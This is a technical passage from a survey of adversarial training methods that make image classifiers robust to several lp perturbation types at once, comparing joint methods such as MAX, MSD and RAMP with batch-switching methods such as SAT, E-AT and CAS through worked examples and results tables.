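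Suppose an image has a loss of 2.1 under the ℓ∞ attack, 0.6 under ℓ2 and 1.5 under ℓ1. Its AVG loss is 1.4, and the weight update uses the average of the three gradients. Its MAX loss is 2.1, and the update uses only the ℓ∞ gradient. One setting of the weights can therefore have a lower AVG loss than another but a higher MAX loss.

| Weights | ℓ∞ loss | ℓ2 loss | ℓ1 loss | AVG | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
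| current | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| option 1 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| option 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Option 1 has the lower AVG loss, even though it doesn't reduce the loss on the strongest attack. Option 2 increases the ℓ2 loss but has the lower MAX loss.

MAX matches union accuracy more closely than AVG does. When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. A MAX loss below 0.69 therefore means that none of the trainer's attacks fooled the network on that image. The AVG loss can be below 0.69 even when an attack succeeds. For example, if the successful attack has a loss of 1.5 and two others have losses of 0.1, the mean is 0.57.

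MAX trains only on the attack with the highest loss for each image, so an attack can be missing from many updates. This is much less likely to cause forgetting than a long phase without the attack, because MAX compares the losses again each time it trains on the image. If training on ℓ∞ pushed the ℓ1 loss above the ℓ∞ loss, the next update on that image would use the ℓ1 attack.

### The first measurements of the trade-off

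Tramèr and Boneh tested both objectives on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 and an ℓ1 limit of about 7.8, both smaller than the limits that later became usual. A network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks reached 71.0% accuracy against them, and one trained only on ℓ1 attacks reached 66.2% against those. Without a trade-off, one network could match both figures. Its average accuracy would then be 68.6%, and its union accuracy could be as high as 66.2%, depending on how much its errors under the two attacks overlapped.

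| Training | Union accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4 | 44.9 |
| ℓ1 only | 53.1 | 60.0 |
| AVG | 59.4 | 62.5 |
| MAX | 61.1 | 64.1 |
| no trade-off | 66.2 | 68.6 |

MAX fell 5.1 points short of the ideal union accuracy, and AVG fell 6.8 points short. The difference between them is about the size of the sampling error, since the test used 1,000 images. Results were similar for ℓ∞ attacks combined with small rotations and shifts, where MAX reached 65.7% union accuracy and the ideal was 71.0%.

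Both joint networks had 100% accuracy on the training set, so the conflict appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorized more because they did not learn features that resist both attacks.

On MNIST, joint training against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 failed for another reason. The network's first layer learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. This stops ℓ∞ attacks, because most MNIST pixels are black and none may change by more than 0.3. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can push a pixel past the threshold, but the gradient is zero below it, so PGD has no direction to follow. The training attacks therefore failed and the loss was misleadingly low, while gradient-free attacks cut accuracy to about 50%. Because of this problem, called gradient masking, the reliability of joint training depends on the attack algorithms it uses.

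### MSD: choosing the attack type at every step

AVG and MAX run each attack separately, so each one searches only its own perturbation set. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, proposed multi steepest descent (MSD), which builds a single perturbation and reconsiders the attack type as it goes:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values at the current point, starting from the unaltered image.
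2. Make three candidate moves. The ℓ∞ move changes every value by the same amount, the ℓ2 move follows the gradient itself, and the ℓ1 move changes only a few values with the largest gradients.
3. Pull each candidate back into its own perturbation set.
4. Measure the loss at all three and keep the candidate with the highest.
5. Repeat from there until the attack has used up its steps, then train on the result.

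MAX also trains on one perturbation per image, but it runs three complete attacks and compares only their end points. In MSD, an ℓ1 move can start where an ℓ∞ move stopped. The final perturbation still belongs to one of the three sets, because the last step pulls it back there. MSD also needs less computation for the same number of steps. Its three candidates share one gradient, so a ten-step attack needs ten gradients and 30 loss evaluations, while MAX needs 30 gradients. But MSD is greedy, so it may choose the move that raises the loss most now and end at a less harmful perturbation than a full attack of another type would have found.

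Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with limits of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

| Training | ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ2 (%) | ℓ1 (%) | Union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 only | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| AVG | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| MAX | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| MSD | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

MSD was 2.7 points less accurate against ℓ∞ attacks than the ℓ∞-only network, and 2.7 points more accurate against ℓ2 attacks than the ℓ2-only network. On MNIST, it reached a union accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for MAX and 34.9% for AVG. It was also easier to tune on MNIST. About 40% of the MSD runs had a union accuracy above 50%, while only 10% of the settings tried for MAX had a union accuracy above 40%.

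MSD's advantage over MAX disappeared when Croce and Hein retrained the methods on CIFAR-10 in 2022 and tested them with AutoAttack. Union accuracy was 44.0% for MAX and 43.9% for MSD. A weak ℓ1 attack in the original experiments may explain the earlier gap. A network that Maini and colleagues trained on ℓ1 alone resisted the gradient-based training attack reasonably well, but had only 7.9% accuracy when they added gradient-free attacks. This weakness may have hurt MAX more because MAX depends on the end point of that ℓ1 attack, while MSD can reach harmful ℓ1 changes in other ways.

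### RAMP: tying two predictions together

Jiang and Singh designed RAMP for the case where a network already resists one attack and has to learn another. Their starting point was the large loss of ℓ∞ robustness after one epoch of ℓ1 training. RAMP adds a penalty to the MAX loss to limit it:

$$L_{\text{RAMP}} = L_{\text{MAX}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in C}\text{KL}\big(p_q(x_i)\,\|\,p_r(x_i)\big)$$

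Here $p_q$ and $p_r$ are the network's predicted probabilities under attack $q$, which it already resists (usually ℓ∞), and under the new attack $r$ (usually ℓ1). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The sum covers only $C$, the $n_c$ images in the batch that the network classifies correctly under attack $q$, since matching a wrong prediction would teach the network a mistake.

Suppose the first of three classes is correct, and the network's probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) under the ℓ∞ attack and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) under the ℓ1 attack. The MAX loss is the loss under the worse attack, −ln 0.3 = 1.20. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) = 0.37. With λ = 0.5, the total loss is 1.20 + 0.5 × 0.37 = 1.39, and the penalty pushes the ℓ1 prediction towards the correct ℓ∞ one.

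RAMP saves computation by using two attack types instead of three. Jiang and Singh pick the two whose perturbation sets have the largest volumes, which they say are ℓ∞ and ℓ1 at the usual CIFAR-10 limits. But the standard formulas give ℓ2 a larger volume than ℓ1 in 3,072 dimensions. The choice is still sensible, because mixtures of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes cover every ℓ2 change within the usual limit.

A separate component, gradient projection, deals with the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. In each epoch, the trainer makes two copies of the network and trains one on unaltered images and the other on attacked ones. For each layer, let $g_n$ and $g_a$ be the resulting changes in the weights and $c$ the cosine of the angle between them. The new weights are

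$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \beta\,\max(c,0)\,g_n + (1-\beta)\,g_a$$

with β = 0.5. If $g_a$ = (1, 0) and $g_n$ = (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and the weights move by (0.68, 0.24). If the two changes point more than 90 degrees apart, the update ignores $g_n$.

The clearest test of how well RAMP limits forgetting is to compare its fine-tuning results with those of single switches from ℓ∞ to ℓ1. Its results can also be compared with E-AT's.

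| Network and training | ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ1 (%) | Union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10: ℓ∞ only | 65.6 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| then ℓ1 | 33.9 | 70.2 | at most 33.9 |
| then E-AT | 54.4 | 58.0 | 51.6 |
| then RAMP | 54.7 | 57.9 | 53.3 |
| XCiT-S, ImageNet: ℓ∞ only | 41.7 | 2.7 | at most 2.7 |
| then ℓ1 | 25.2 | 33.9 | at most 25.2 |
| then E-AT | 38.1 | 23.8 | 23.4 |
| then RAMP | 35.7 | 30.0 | 29.1 |

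With RAMP, ℓ∞ accuracy fell by about 11 points on CIFAR-10 instead of 32, and by 6 points on ImageNet instead of 16.5. The first two CIFAR-10 rows come from a smaller test of 1,000 images, but the differences are far larger than the sampling error.

RAMP's gains over E-AT have different sources on the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against ℓ∞ and against ℓ1 hardly changed, so union accuracy rose because the images classified correctly under each attack overlapped more. On ImageNet, accuracy rose 6.2 points against ℓ1, the attack the network had resisted less well, but fell 2.4 points both against ℓ∞ and on unaltered images.

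Whether the penalty caused these gains is less clear, because RAMP also contains the MAX loss and E-AT does not. Jiang and Singh compared RAMP with MAX on a ResNet-18 at two other sets of limits. In fine-tuning, RAMP's union accuracy was 60.1% against 60.0% for MAX with a smaller ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, and 36.9% against 36.6% with a larger ℓ2 limit of 1.5. They give a value of β, the gradient projection parameter, only for training from scratch, so the fine-tuning runs probably isolate the penalty, and its effect there is close to zero. In training from scratch, where RAMP also uses gradient projection, it led MAX by 2.7 points with the smaller ℓ∞ limit and by 1.5 points with the larger ℓ2 limit.

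Gradient projection has a small effect by itself. Adding it to ordinary ℓ∞ training raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3% and accuracy on unaltered images from 84.2% to 84.5%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell as the penalty's weight, λ, grew.

The starting network also affected the final robustness. After RAMP fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 first trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 45.5% accuracy against ℓ∞ and 47.0% against ℓ1, while one first trained against ℓ1 attacks had 42.6% against ℓ∞ and 48.1% against ℓ1. A short period of joint training therefore doesn't fully remove the effect of the initial training.

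### How much trade-off remains

Training from scratch removes that influence. The table shows ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at the usual limits. Jiang and Singh trained the RAMP network with λ = 5, and the other networks are from Croce and Hein.

| Training | ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ2 (%) | ℓ1 (%) | Union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| ℓ1 only | 22.0 | 64.9 | 60.3 | at most 22.0 |
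| AVG | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| MAX | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| MSD | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| RAMP | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 |

RAMP's lead of 0.6 points over MAX is no larger than the variation between runs. With λ = 2, the two methods have the same union accuracy, but RAMP is more accurate on unaltered images (82.1% compared with 80.4%).

Compared with the single-attack networks, MAX loses 2.4 points against ℓ∞ and 11.7 against ℓ1, a total of 14.1. The total is 14.0 for MSD, 14.1 for RAMP and 15.5 for AVG. After several years of work, the joint methods differ mainly in how they divide the lost accuracy between the two attacks, and much less in the total. For union accuracy, the best division protects accuracy against ℓ∞, the harder attack to resist at these limits. If 48.1% is the most this network can reach against ℓ∞, RAMP is within 3.5 points of the highest possible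 union accuracy.

Conflicting gradients seem to explain only a little of the loss. PCGrad is a joint method that removes the opposing part of each gradient when two attacks' gradients point more than 90 degrees apart. When Wang and colleagues used it with 21 attack types, weighted average accuracy was higher than with AVG by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 0.7 on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

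### Results since RAMP

Newer methods report further gains, but mostly under conditions that prevent a direct comparison with RAMP's 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet.

*Generalist++* (2025) trains a separate network for each attack, averages their weights, and periodically restarts all of them from the average. A WideResNet-32-10 trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 53.3% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 68.1% against ℓ2 attacks, compared with 46.7% and 67.1% for MSD. The paper's "Union" figure of 60.7% is the mean of the two accuracies, but true union accuracy cannot exceed 53.3%. The experiment did not include ℓ1 attacks.

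*S2O* (2026) extends RAMP with a penalty on correlations between weights. On a ResNet-18, union accuracy rose from 59.1% to 59.9% with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, and from 37.1% to 37.5% with an ℓ2 limit of 1.5.

A more radical change is to stop using one set of weights against every attack. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, train one network on ℓ1 and another on ℓ∞, then find a curve of well-performing weights between them. From this curve they take four specialists, one for unaltered images and one for each ℓp type. In the final network, the specialists share all but three layers, where a router picks one specialist's version for each image. Union accuracy was 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% for MSD, and 39.7% on ImageNet-100, compared with 35.8%. With five specialist layers, it rose to 19.5% and 42.9%. ImageNet-100 has a tenth of ImageNet's classes, and the ℓ1 limit was 75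 instead of 255, so these figures are hard to compare with RAMP's 29.1%.

An attacker can also target the routing. Zhang and Wang built an ℓ∞ attack that steers images to the ℓ1 specialist and then fools it. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under this attack was 14.6%, compared with 19.7% under ℓ∞ AutoAttack. If the 14.6% describes the whole network, its true union accuracy is at most 14.6%, slightly below the figure for MSD. On ImageNet-100, accuracy under the same attack was 38.2%, still above the figure for MSD. Allowing more specialized experts improved the AutoAttack results on ImageNet-100 but cut accuracy under the routing attack to 15.7%.

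None of these three papers reports union accuracy over ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 at the usual limits, so none replaces the 53.3% result, though other methods may have passed it. Many published defences remain far from robust to all three attack types. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench and found that accuracy under the worst ℓp type was on average 23.5 points lower than under ℓ∞. Models trained on ℓ∞ were usually weakest against ℓ1.

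### Cost and unforeseen attacks

The computation that AVG and MAX require grows in proportion to the number of attacks. With three ten-step attacks, AVG needs 33 gradient computations per batch, compared with 11 for a single attack. With 21 attack types, ten epochs of AVG took Wang and colleagues about 13 hours, compared with 40 minutes for methods that use one attack per batch. MSD computes fewer gradients by sharing them, but only among attacks that move pixel values in small steps, which excludes rotations, for example. RAMP's shortcut of dropping ℓ2 depends on how the ℓp sets overlap, and an arbitrary list of attacks may have no such overlap.

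Joint training also requires the trainer to know every attack in advance. Joint ℓp training helps somewhat against other types of attack. Jiang and Singh tested WideResNet-28-10 networks on six attacks absent from training, including fog, snow and elastic distortion. Union accuracy over the six was 26.1% for RAMP, 24.4% for MAX and 19.1% for a network trained on ℓ∞ alone. Even 26.1% is low, so a trainer who encounters a new attack would probably have to train on it along with all the old ones.

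Even an attacker limited to known types can combine them. Tramèr and Boneh split the permitted change between two attacks, for instance using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed ℓ∞ change on the same image. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 lowered a MAX-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%, as the near-linear behaviour of such networks would suggest. Mixing ℓ∞ with rotations and shifts lowered the accuracy of MAX-trained networks more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. To resist such mixtures, the trainer would have to add them to the list of attacks, which would take more computation.

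## Changing the attack from batch to batch

Running every attack on every batch takes a lot of compute. Batch switching runs only one attack on each batch, so an epoch takes about as long as ordinary adversarial training against a single attack. The model therefore trains without any given attack for a few batches at a time. If robustness fades quickly, these short gaps should leave the model less robust than a jointly trained one.

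### SAT: a random attack for each batch

Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) draws one attack uniformly at random for each batch. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020) proposed it in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* because they conjectured that training has to cover all the attacks, but not all at once.

SAT has the same objective as AVG, the joint method that minimizes the mean loss over all attacks. If $g_1, \dots, g_n$ are the gradients under the n attacks, the expected gradient of a SAT step is their mean, which is the AVG gradient. An epoch of SAT therefore moves the weights in the same average direction as an epoch of AVG, but with three attack types it runs a third as many attacks.

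The two methods differ in that SAT's steps come one after another. A step of size η on attack A followed by one on attack B moves the weights to

$$\theta'' \approx \theta - \eta\,(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B\, g_A$$

where $H_B$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss under B. Two AVG steps produce the same middle term. The last term depends on the order of the attacks, but it is small because η is squared. If the trainer instead takes n steps on A and then n on B, the middle term grows in proportion to n and the last in proportion to n², for as long as the approximation holds. Rapid switching can therefore behave much like joint training even if long phases do not.

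When SAT uses three attacks, the longest run of batches without a given attack is typically only about 15 over three epochs on CIFAR-10. After a single switch from one attack to another, training omits the old attack for all three epochs.

Madaan and colleagues tested SAT on a WideResNet-28-10 with an ℓ1 limit of 7.8 and the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits. On CIFAR-10, SAT's union accuracy was 35.0%, compared with 34.1% for AVG, 39.7% for MAX and 42.7% for MSD. SAT took 5.5 hours to train, while each of the joint methods took more than 16. On SVHN, SAT reached 26.2% and AVG 20.4%, and MAX and MSD again scored higher.

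SAT saved time without improving robustness, so MNG-AC adds two components to it. One is a loss that pushes the network towards the same prediction on the original image, the attacked image and a noisy version. The other is a small network that learns to generate the noise. MNG-AC reached 41.4% on CIFAR-10 in 8.4 hours.

Croce and Hein later got the opposite ranking with the same architecture and an ℓ1 limit of 12. SAT reached 45.7% union accuracy and MNG-AC 43.3%, although MNG-AC took 60% longer per epoch. They ran MNG-AC with its original code, but gave SAT a stronger attack algorithm and a different loss function. MNG-AC's extra components may therefore stop helping once the basic training method is good enough.

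### E-AT: two attacks, chosen by their error

SAT spends a third of its batches on ℓ2 attacks and gives every attack the same share, however well the network already resists it. E-AT (extreme norms adversarial training) drops ℓ2 and chooses between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ with a probability that depends on the network's current errors:

$$P(\ell_1) = \frac{e_1}{e_1 + e_\infty}, \qquad P(\ell_\infty) = \frac{e_\infty}{e_1 + e_\infty}$$

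Here $e_1$ and $e_\infty$ are the shares of training images that the network misclassifies under the corresponding attack. The trainer estimates each share by averaging over the batches on which it ran that attack, and restarts the average at every epoch. This requires no extra attacks.

Croce and Hein fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 whose test accuracy was 48.1% against ℓ∞ and 7.7% against the new attack, ℓ1. If its training errors were similar to its test errors of 0.519 and 0.923, the sampler would initially draw ℓ1 with probability 0.923 / (0.923 + 0.519), or 64%. After three epochs the accuracies were 44.3% and 48.7%, which would lower the probability of ℓ1 to 48%.

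The split of batches between the two attacks never becomes very uneven, because the network's error is high under both. Even if the network failed on every image under one attack and on half under the other, the first attack would get only two thirds of the batches. Training therefore keeps returning to the old attack.

This also helps explain why the adaptive rule does little better than a coin toss between ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Starting from the ℓ∞-trained network, both reached a union accuracy of 42.2%. Starting from an ℓ1-trained one, the adaptive rule reached 40.3% and the coin toss 39.6%. The largest difference on CIFAR-10 came from training a WideResNet-28-10 from scratch, where the adaptive rule reached 46.4% and the coin toss 45.1%. On MNIST the gap was wider, at 50.6% to 45.9%, but the standard deviation there was about four points.

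### Leaving out ℓ2

E-AT never trains on ℓ2 attacks, but an ℓ2 attacker can make changes that are in neither the ℓ1 nor the ℓ∞ set. For example, the attacker could change one of an image's 3,072 numbers by 0.1 and each of the others by 0.005. The largest change exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, and the changes add up to 15.5, which exceeds the ℓ1 limit of 12. But their ℓ2 size is 0.29, which is within the ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

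This change is a mixture of two that the other sets do contain:

- 10% of a change that moves the first number by 1 and leaves the rest alone, which has an ℓ1 size of 1
- 90% of a change that moves all the other numbers by about 0.0056, which is far below the ℓ∞ limit

A linear classifier that resists both of these changes also resists their mixture.

At the usual limits for CIFAR-10, the convex hull of the allowed ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes contains all ℓ2 changes of size up to about 0.62, which is more than the required 0.5. A linear classifier that resists ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks therefore needs no separate ℓ2 training.

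The guarantee is exact only for linear classifiers. A deep network's decision boundary bends, so a mixture of two harmless changes can cross it. Croce and Hein expect the argument to hold approximately because the most common networks consist of many linear pieces.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. MAX training uses whichever attack has the highest loss on each image, and that was almost never ℓ2. In fine-tuning, E-AT reached 68.1% accuracy against ℓ2 and SAT reached 68.0%, even though only SAT had trained on ℓ2. When the networks were trained from scratch, E-AT was 1.6 points behind SAT against ℓ2.

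On MNIST, the condition fails with limits of 0.3 for ℓ∞ and 10 for ℓ1, because the hull covers ℓ2 changes only up to about 1.7 and the tests used an ℓ2 limit of 2. E-AT reached 56.4% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks, compared with 65.7% for SAT, and its union accuracy was about three points lower. Raising the training limits to 0.33 and 14 extends the ℓ2 coverage to about 2.16. Fine-tuning an ℓ2-trained network with E-AT at these limits gave 56.2% union accuracy after five epochs, compared with 53.9% for SAT from scratch. Training from scratch with the larger limits worked less well.

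### Comparison with joint training

Croce and Hein ran both batch-switching methods and the three main joint methods on CIFAR-10 at the usual limits. Every fine-tuning run started from the same ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 and lasted three epochs. The table gives union accuracy (%), with the standard deviation over five runs for fine-tuning and three for training from scratch. The times are for one epoch of training the ResNet-18 on one GPU.

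| Method | ResNet-18, fine-tuned | ResNet-18, from scratch | WideResNet-28-10, from scratch | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 41.0 ± 0.3 | 40.4 ± 0.7 | 45.7 ± 0.6 | 161 |
| E-AT | 42.2 ± 0.8 | 42.4 ± 0.7 | 46.4 ± 0.3 | 160 |
| AVG | 40.6 ± 0.4 | 40.1 ± 0.8 | 45.1 ± 1.1 | 479 |
| MAX | 42.2 ± 0.6 | 44.0 ± 0.7 | 47.4 ± 0.8 | 466 |
| MSD | 42.6 ± 0.2 | 43.9 ± 0.8 | 46.9 ± 0.1 | 306 |

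SAT and AVG have the same objective, so the difference between them is the best available measure of forgetting between batches, and it shows no sign of forgetting. SAT is 0.3 to 0.6 points ahead in all three columns, which is about the size of the spread. SAT led by 0.4 points when fine-tuning started from an ℓ2-trained network, and AVG led by 0.3 when it started from an ℓ1-trained one.

The comparison slightly favors SAT and E-AT because Croce and Hein trained both with the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack, but used ordinary PGD and an older ℓ1 attack for the joint methods. The better training attack could hide a small loss of robustness caused by switching.

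MAX and MSD beat SAT by 1.2 to 3.6 points. Forgetting is unlikely to explain this gap, because AVG includes every attack in every batch and trails MAX and MSD by at least as much. The gap comes mostly from how much each method emphasizes each attack. MAX trains mostly on ℓ∞, the harder attack to resist here, which raises union accuracy and lowers accuracy against ℓ1. When trained from scratch, ResNet-18 had 40.7% accuracy against ℓ∞ and 54.0% against ℓ1 with SAT, compared with 45.7% and 48.6% with MAX.

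Adding up the points each method loses relative to the single-attack ResNet-18s removes much of this effect. Summed over ℓ∞ and ℓ1, SAT loses 13.7 points and E-AT 12.4, while the joint methods, including RAMP, lose between 14.0 and 15.5. If the gaps between batches caused much forgetting, batch switching should lose more than joint training, but it loses slightly less. Most of the loss is therefore probably a trade-off, at least for training methods of this kind.

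In fine-tuning, E-AT's union accuracy is level with MAX's and within the spread of MSD's, and an epoch of E-AT takes a third as long as one of MAX and half as long as one of MSD. When the ResNet-18 is trained from scratch, both joint methods, MAX and MSD, lead E-AT by about 1.5 points, twice the spread. But these comparisons give each method the same number of epochs, so E-AT gets less computation. Almost nine epochs of E-AT fit in the time of three epochs of MAX, and in a separate run E-AT's union accuracy rose from 41.2% after three epochs to 42.6% after seven.

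Starting from a network that already resists one attack saves even more time. After 15 epochs of E-AT, the same ResNet-18 reached 43.2%, within about one standard deviation of MAX from scratch. Based on the times in the table, 80 epochs of MAX take about 10.4 hours, while training the ℓ∞ network for 80 epochs and then fine-tuning it for 15 takes about 4 hours. The fine-tuning alone takes 40 minutes.

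On ImageNet, Croce and Hein used 15 attack steps for ℓ1 and five for ℓ∞, so training time depends on the choice of attack. One epoch took about 6 hours on ℓ∞ alone, 20 on ℓ1 alone and 13.5 with E-AT. After one epoch of fine-tuning an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50, union accuracy was 21.7% with E-AT and 19.4% with SAT. SAT may have done worse because it spends a third of this short run on ℓ2, which leaves fewer batches for ℓ1, where the network started with zero accuracy.

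### How much of the loss was avoidable

E-AT and a single switch start from the same network and train for the same number of epochs, so comparing them directly estimates how much robustness a network loses only because training stops using the old attack. In the table, "switch" means fine-tuning on the new attack alone. The first two networks are for CIFAR-10 and the other two are for ImageNet. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer.

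| Network | Old attack, new attack | Old robustness lost: switch (points) | Old robustness lost: E-AT (points) | New accuracy: switch (%) | New accuracy: E-AT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ∞, ℓ1 | 31.7 | 11.3 | 70.2 | 58.3 |
| ResNet-18 | ℓ1, ℓ∞ | 34.9 | 4.6 | 44.2 | 40.3 |
| DeiT-S | ℓ∞, ℓ1 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 30.1 | 24.8 |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, ℓ1 | 11.8 | 2.5 | 27.4 | 24.0 |

E-AT avoided about 20 of the 31.7 points of loss on the largest network, and between 71% and 87% of the loss on the other three. However, it also lowered accuracy against the new attack by 3 to 12 points on all four networks.

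The apparent size of the avoidable share also depends on which joint result is the reference. Compared with a MAX-trained ResNet-18, about 12 of the 34.9 points in the second row seemed to be a trade-off. With E-AT as the reference, that figure falls to 4.6, but the E-AT network has 40.3% accuracy against ℓ∞, while the MAX network has 45.7%. Neither figure is the definitive size of the trade-off, because the two methods give up different amounts of robustness to each attack.

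The 11.3 points of ℓ∞ accuracy that the WideResNet-70-16 still lost may not all be due to a trade-off between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness. Croce and Hein fine-tuned five large ℓ∞-trained networks with E-AT, and those that started with higher ℓ∞ accuracy generally lost more of it. The one that started at 50.9% lost 4.9 points, the three that started between 56.6% and 62.9% lost 6.5 to 9.0, and the WideResNet-70-16, which started at 65.6%, lost 11.3. Part of this pattern may arise because three epochs with a simpler recipe undo some of the benefit of a long, carefully tuned training run, whatever attacks they use. Fine-tuning the WideResNet-70-16 for three epochs on ℓ∞ alone would test this, because any ℓ∞ accuracy it lost could not come from a conflict with ℓ1.

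### CAS: choosing among 21 attacks

With three attacks, each one returns after a few batches, but with 21 the gaps are longer and the trainer has to choose which attacks to use in the limited number of batches. *Calibrated Adversarial Sampling* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the paper that contains the limit on weight drift, uses a bandit algorithm to make this choice. In its method, CAS, the reward for choosing an attack is an estimate of how much training on it improves robustness.

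The reward for an attack v has two parts. One measures progress against v itself: the downward slope of the logarithm of its loss over its most recent batches, multiplied by a weight $w_v$ that the trainer assigns. The other estimates how training on v affects every other attack k:

$$R_v^{\text{trade-off}} = \sum_{k \ne v} w_k\, s_{v,k}\, \ln\frac{L_k^{\text{previous}}}{L_k^{\text{latest}}}$$

$L_k^{\text{previous}}$ and $L_k^{\text{latest}}$ are the losses from the last two times the trainer used k, and $s_{v,k}$ is the share of the batches in between that used v. If the loss rose, the logarithm is negative and v gets a penalty.

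The trainer then converts the total reward $R_v$ into a score and draws the next attack with a probability proportional to the score times the weight:

$$\text{score}_v = e^{\alpha R_v} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_v}}, \qquad P(v) = \frac{w_v\,\text{score}_v}{\sum_j w_j\,\text{score}_j}$$

$N$ is the number of draws so far, and $N_v$ is the number of times v was drawn. The square root raises the score of attacks that the trainer has rarely used, so no attack goes unused for long. In the main experiments, α is 10.

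Suppose the ℓ∞ loss rises from 1.50 to 1.65 between two ℓ∞ batches, and one of the five batches in between used wood grain. With a weight of 6 for ℓ∞, the penalty for wood grain is 6 × 0.2 × ln(1.50/1.65), or −0.114. If wood grain's reward is otherwise zero, the exponential term falls from 1 to 0.32. After 1,000 draws, 30 of them wood grain, the square-root term is 0.68, so its score is 1.00 instead of 1.68. The trainer will then draw wood grain about 60% as often as it would without the penalty.

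The estimate is crude. It attributes a rise in loss to the other attacks in the interval in proportion to how often they appeared, whether or not they did any harm. The two losses also come from different images, so a 10% rise could be chance. The method relies on many noisy estimates being roughly right on average.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned robust ResNet-18s for ten epochs on three ℓp attacks and 18 others, most of them semantic attacks such as snow and blur. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each ℓp attack has a weight of 6 and each other attack a weight of 1, so the two groups count equally in the average accuracy. For SVHN, the attacks with a weight of 6 are snow, fog and blur instead. The table shows the weighted average accuracy (%) and its standard deviation over five runs.

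| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | 33.51 | 16.61 | 40.20 |
| fixed cycle | 51.23 ± 0.15 | 27.12 ± 0.30 | 53.03 ± 0.49 |
| SAT | 51.41 ± 0.40 | 27.53 ± 0.46 | 55.91 ± 0.73 |
| E-AT | 51.50 ± 0.33 | 27.62 ± 0.48 | 56.32 ± 0.71 |
| AVG | 51.46 ± 0.23 | 27.43 ± 0.32 | 56.33 ± 0.41 |
| CAS | 51.79 ± 0.35 | 27.99 ± 0.37 | 57.76 ± 0.67 |

E-AT here extends its rule to all 21 attacks, drawing those with a higher error more often.

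The match between SAT and AVG is again the most useful result on forgetting. Their averages differ by 0.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.10 on CIFAR-100 and 0.42 on SVHN, all within the spread. Even with batches divided among 21 attacks, AVG's much longer training brought no measurable benefit.

CAS leads on all three datasets, but its margins over SAT, E-AT and AVG on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are at most about 1.5 times its own spread. Its 1.4-point lead on SVHN is clearly larger. On CIFAR-10, CAS's average accuracy is 0.9 points lower than SAT's on the ℓp attacks and 1.7 points higher on the 18 other attacks.

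Removing the trade-off part of the reward lowers CAS to 51.42% on CIFAR-10, 27.54% on CIFAR-100 and 55.77% on SVHN, which almost exactly matches SAT. The crude estimate of harm to robustness against other attacks therefore seems to account for the whole gain. Computing it takes little time, since CAS took only 21 seconds longer than SAT over the ten epochs.

PCGrad deals with the same conflicts by changing the gradients instead of the schedule. When the gradients for attacks A and B conflict, it replaces $g_A$ with

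$$g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\, g_B$$

and changes $g_B$ in the same way. For $g_A$ = (1, 0) and $g_B$ = (−0.5, 1), the new gradients are (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 1), and to first order a small step along either no longer raises the loss under the other attack. Adding PCGrad's gains to AVG's results puts it at about 52.1% on CIFAR-10, 28.1% on CIFAR-100 and 57.6% on SVHN, within about 0.3 points of CAS each time. But it needs a separate gradient for every attack on every batch, so it cannot be cheaper than AVG.

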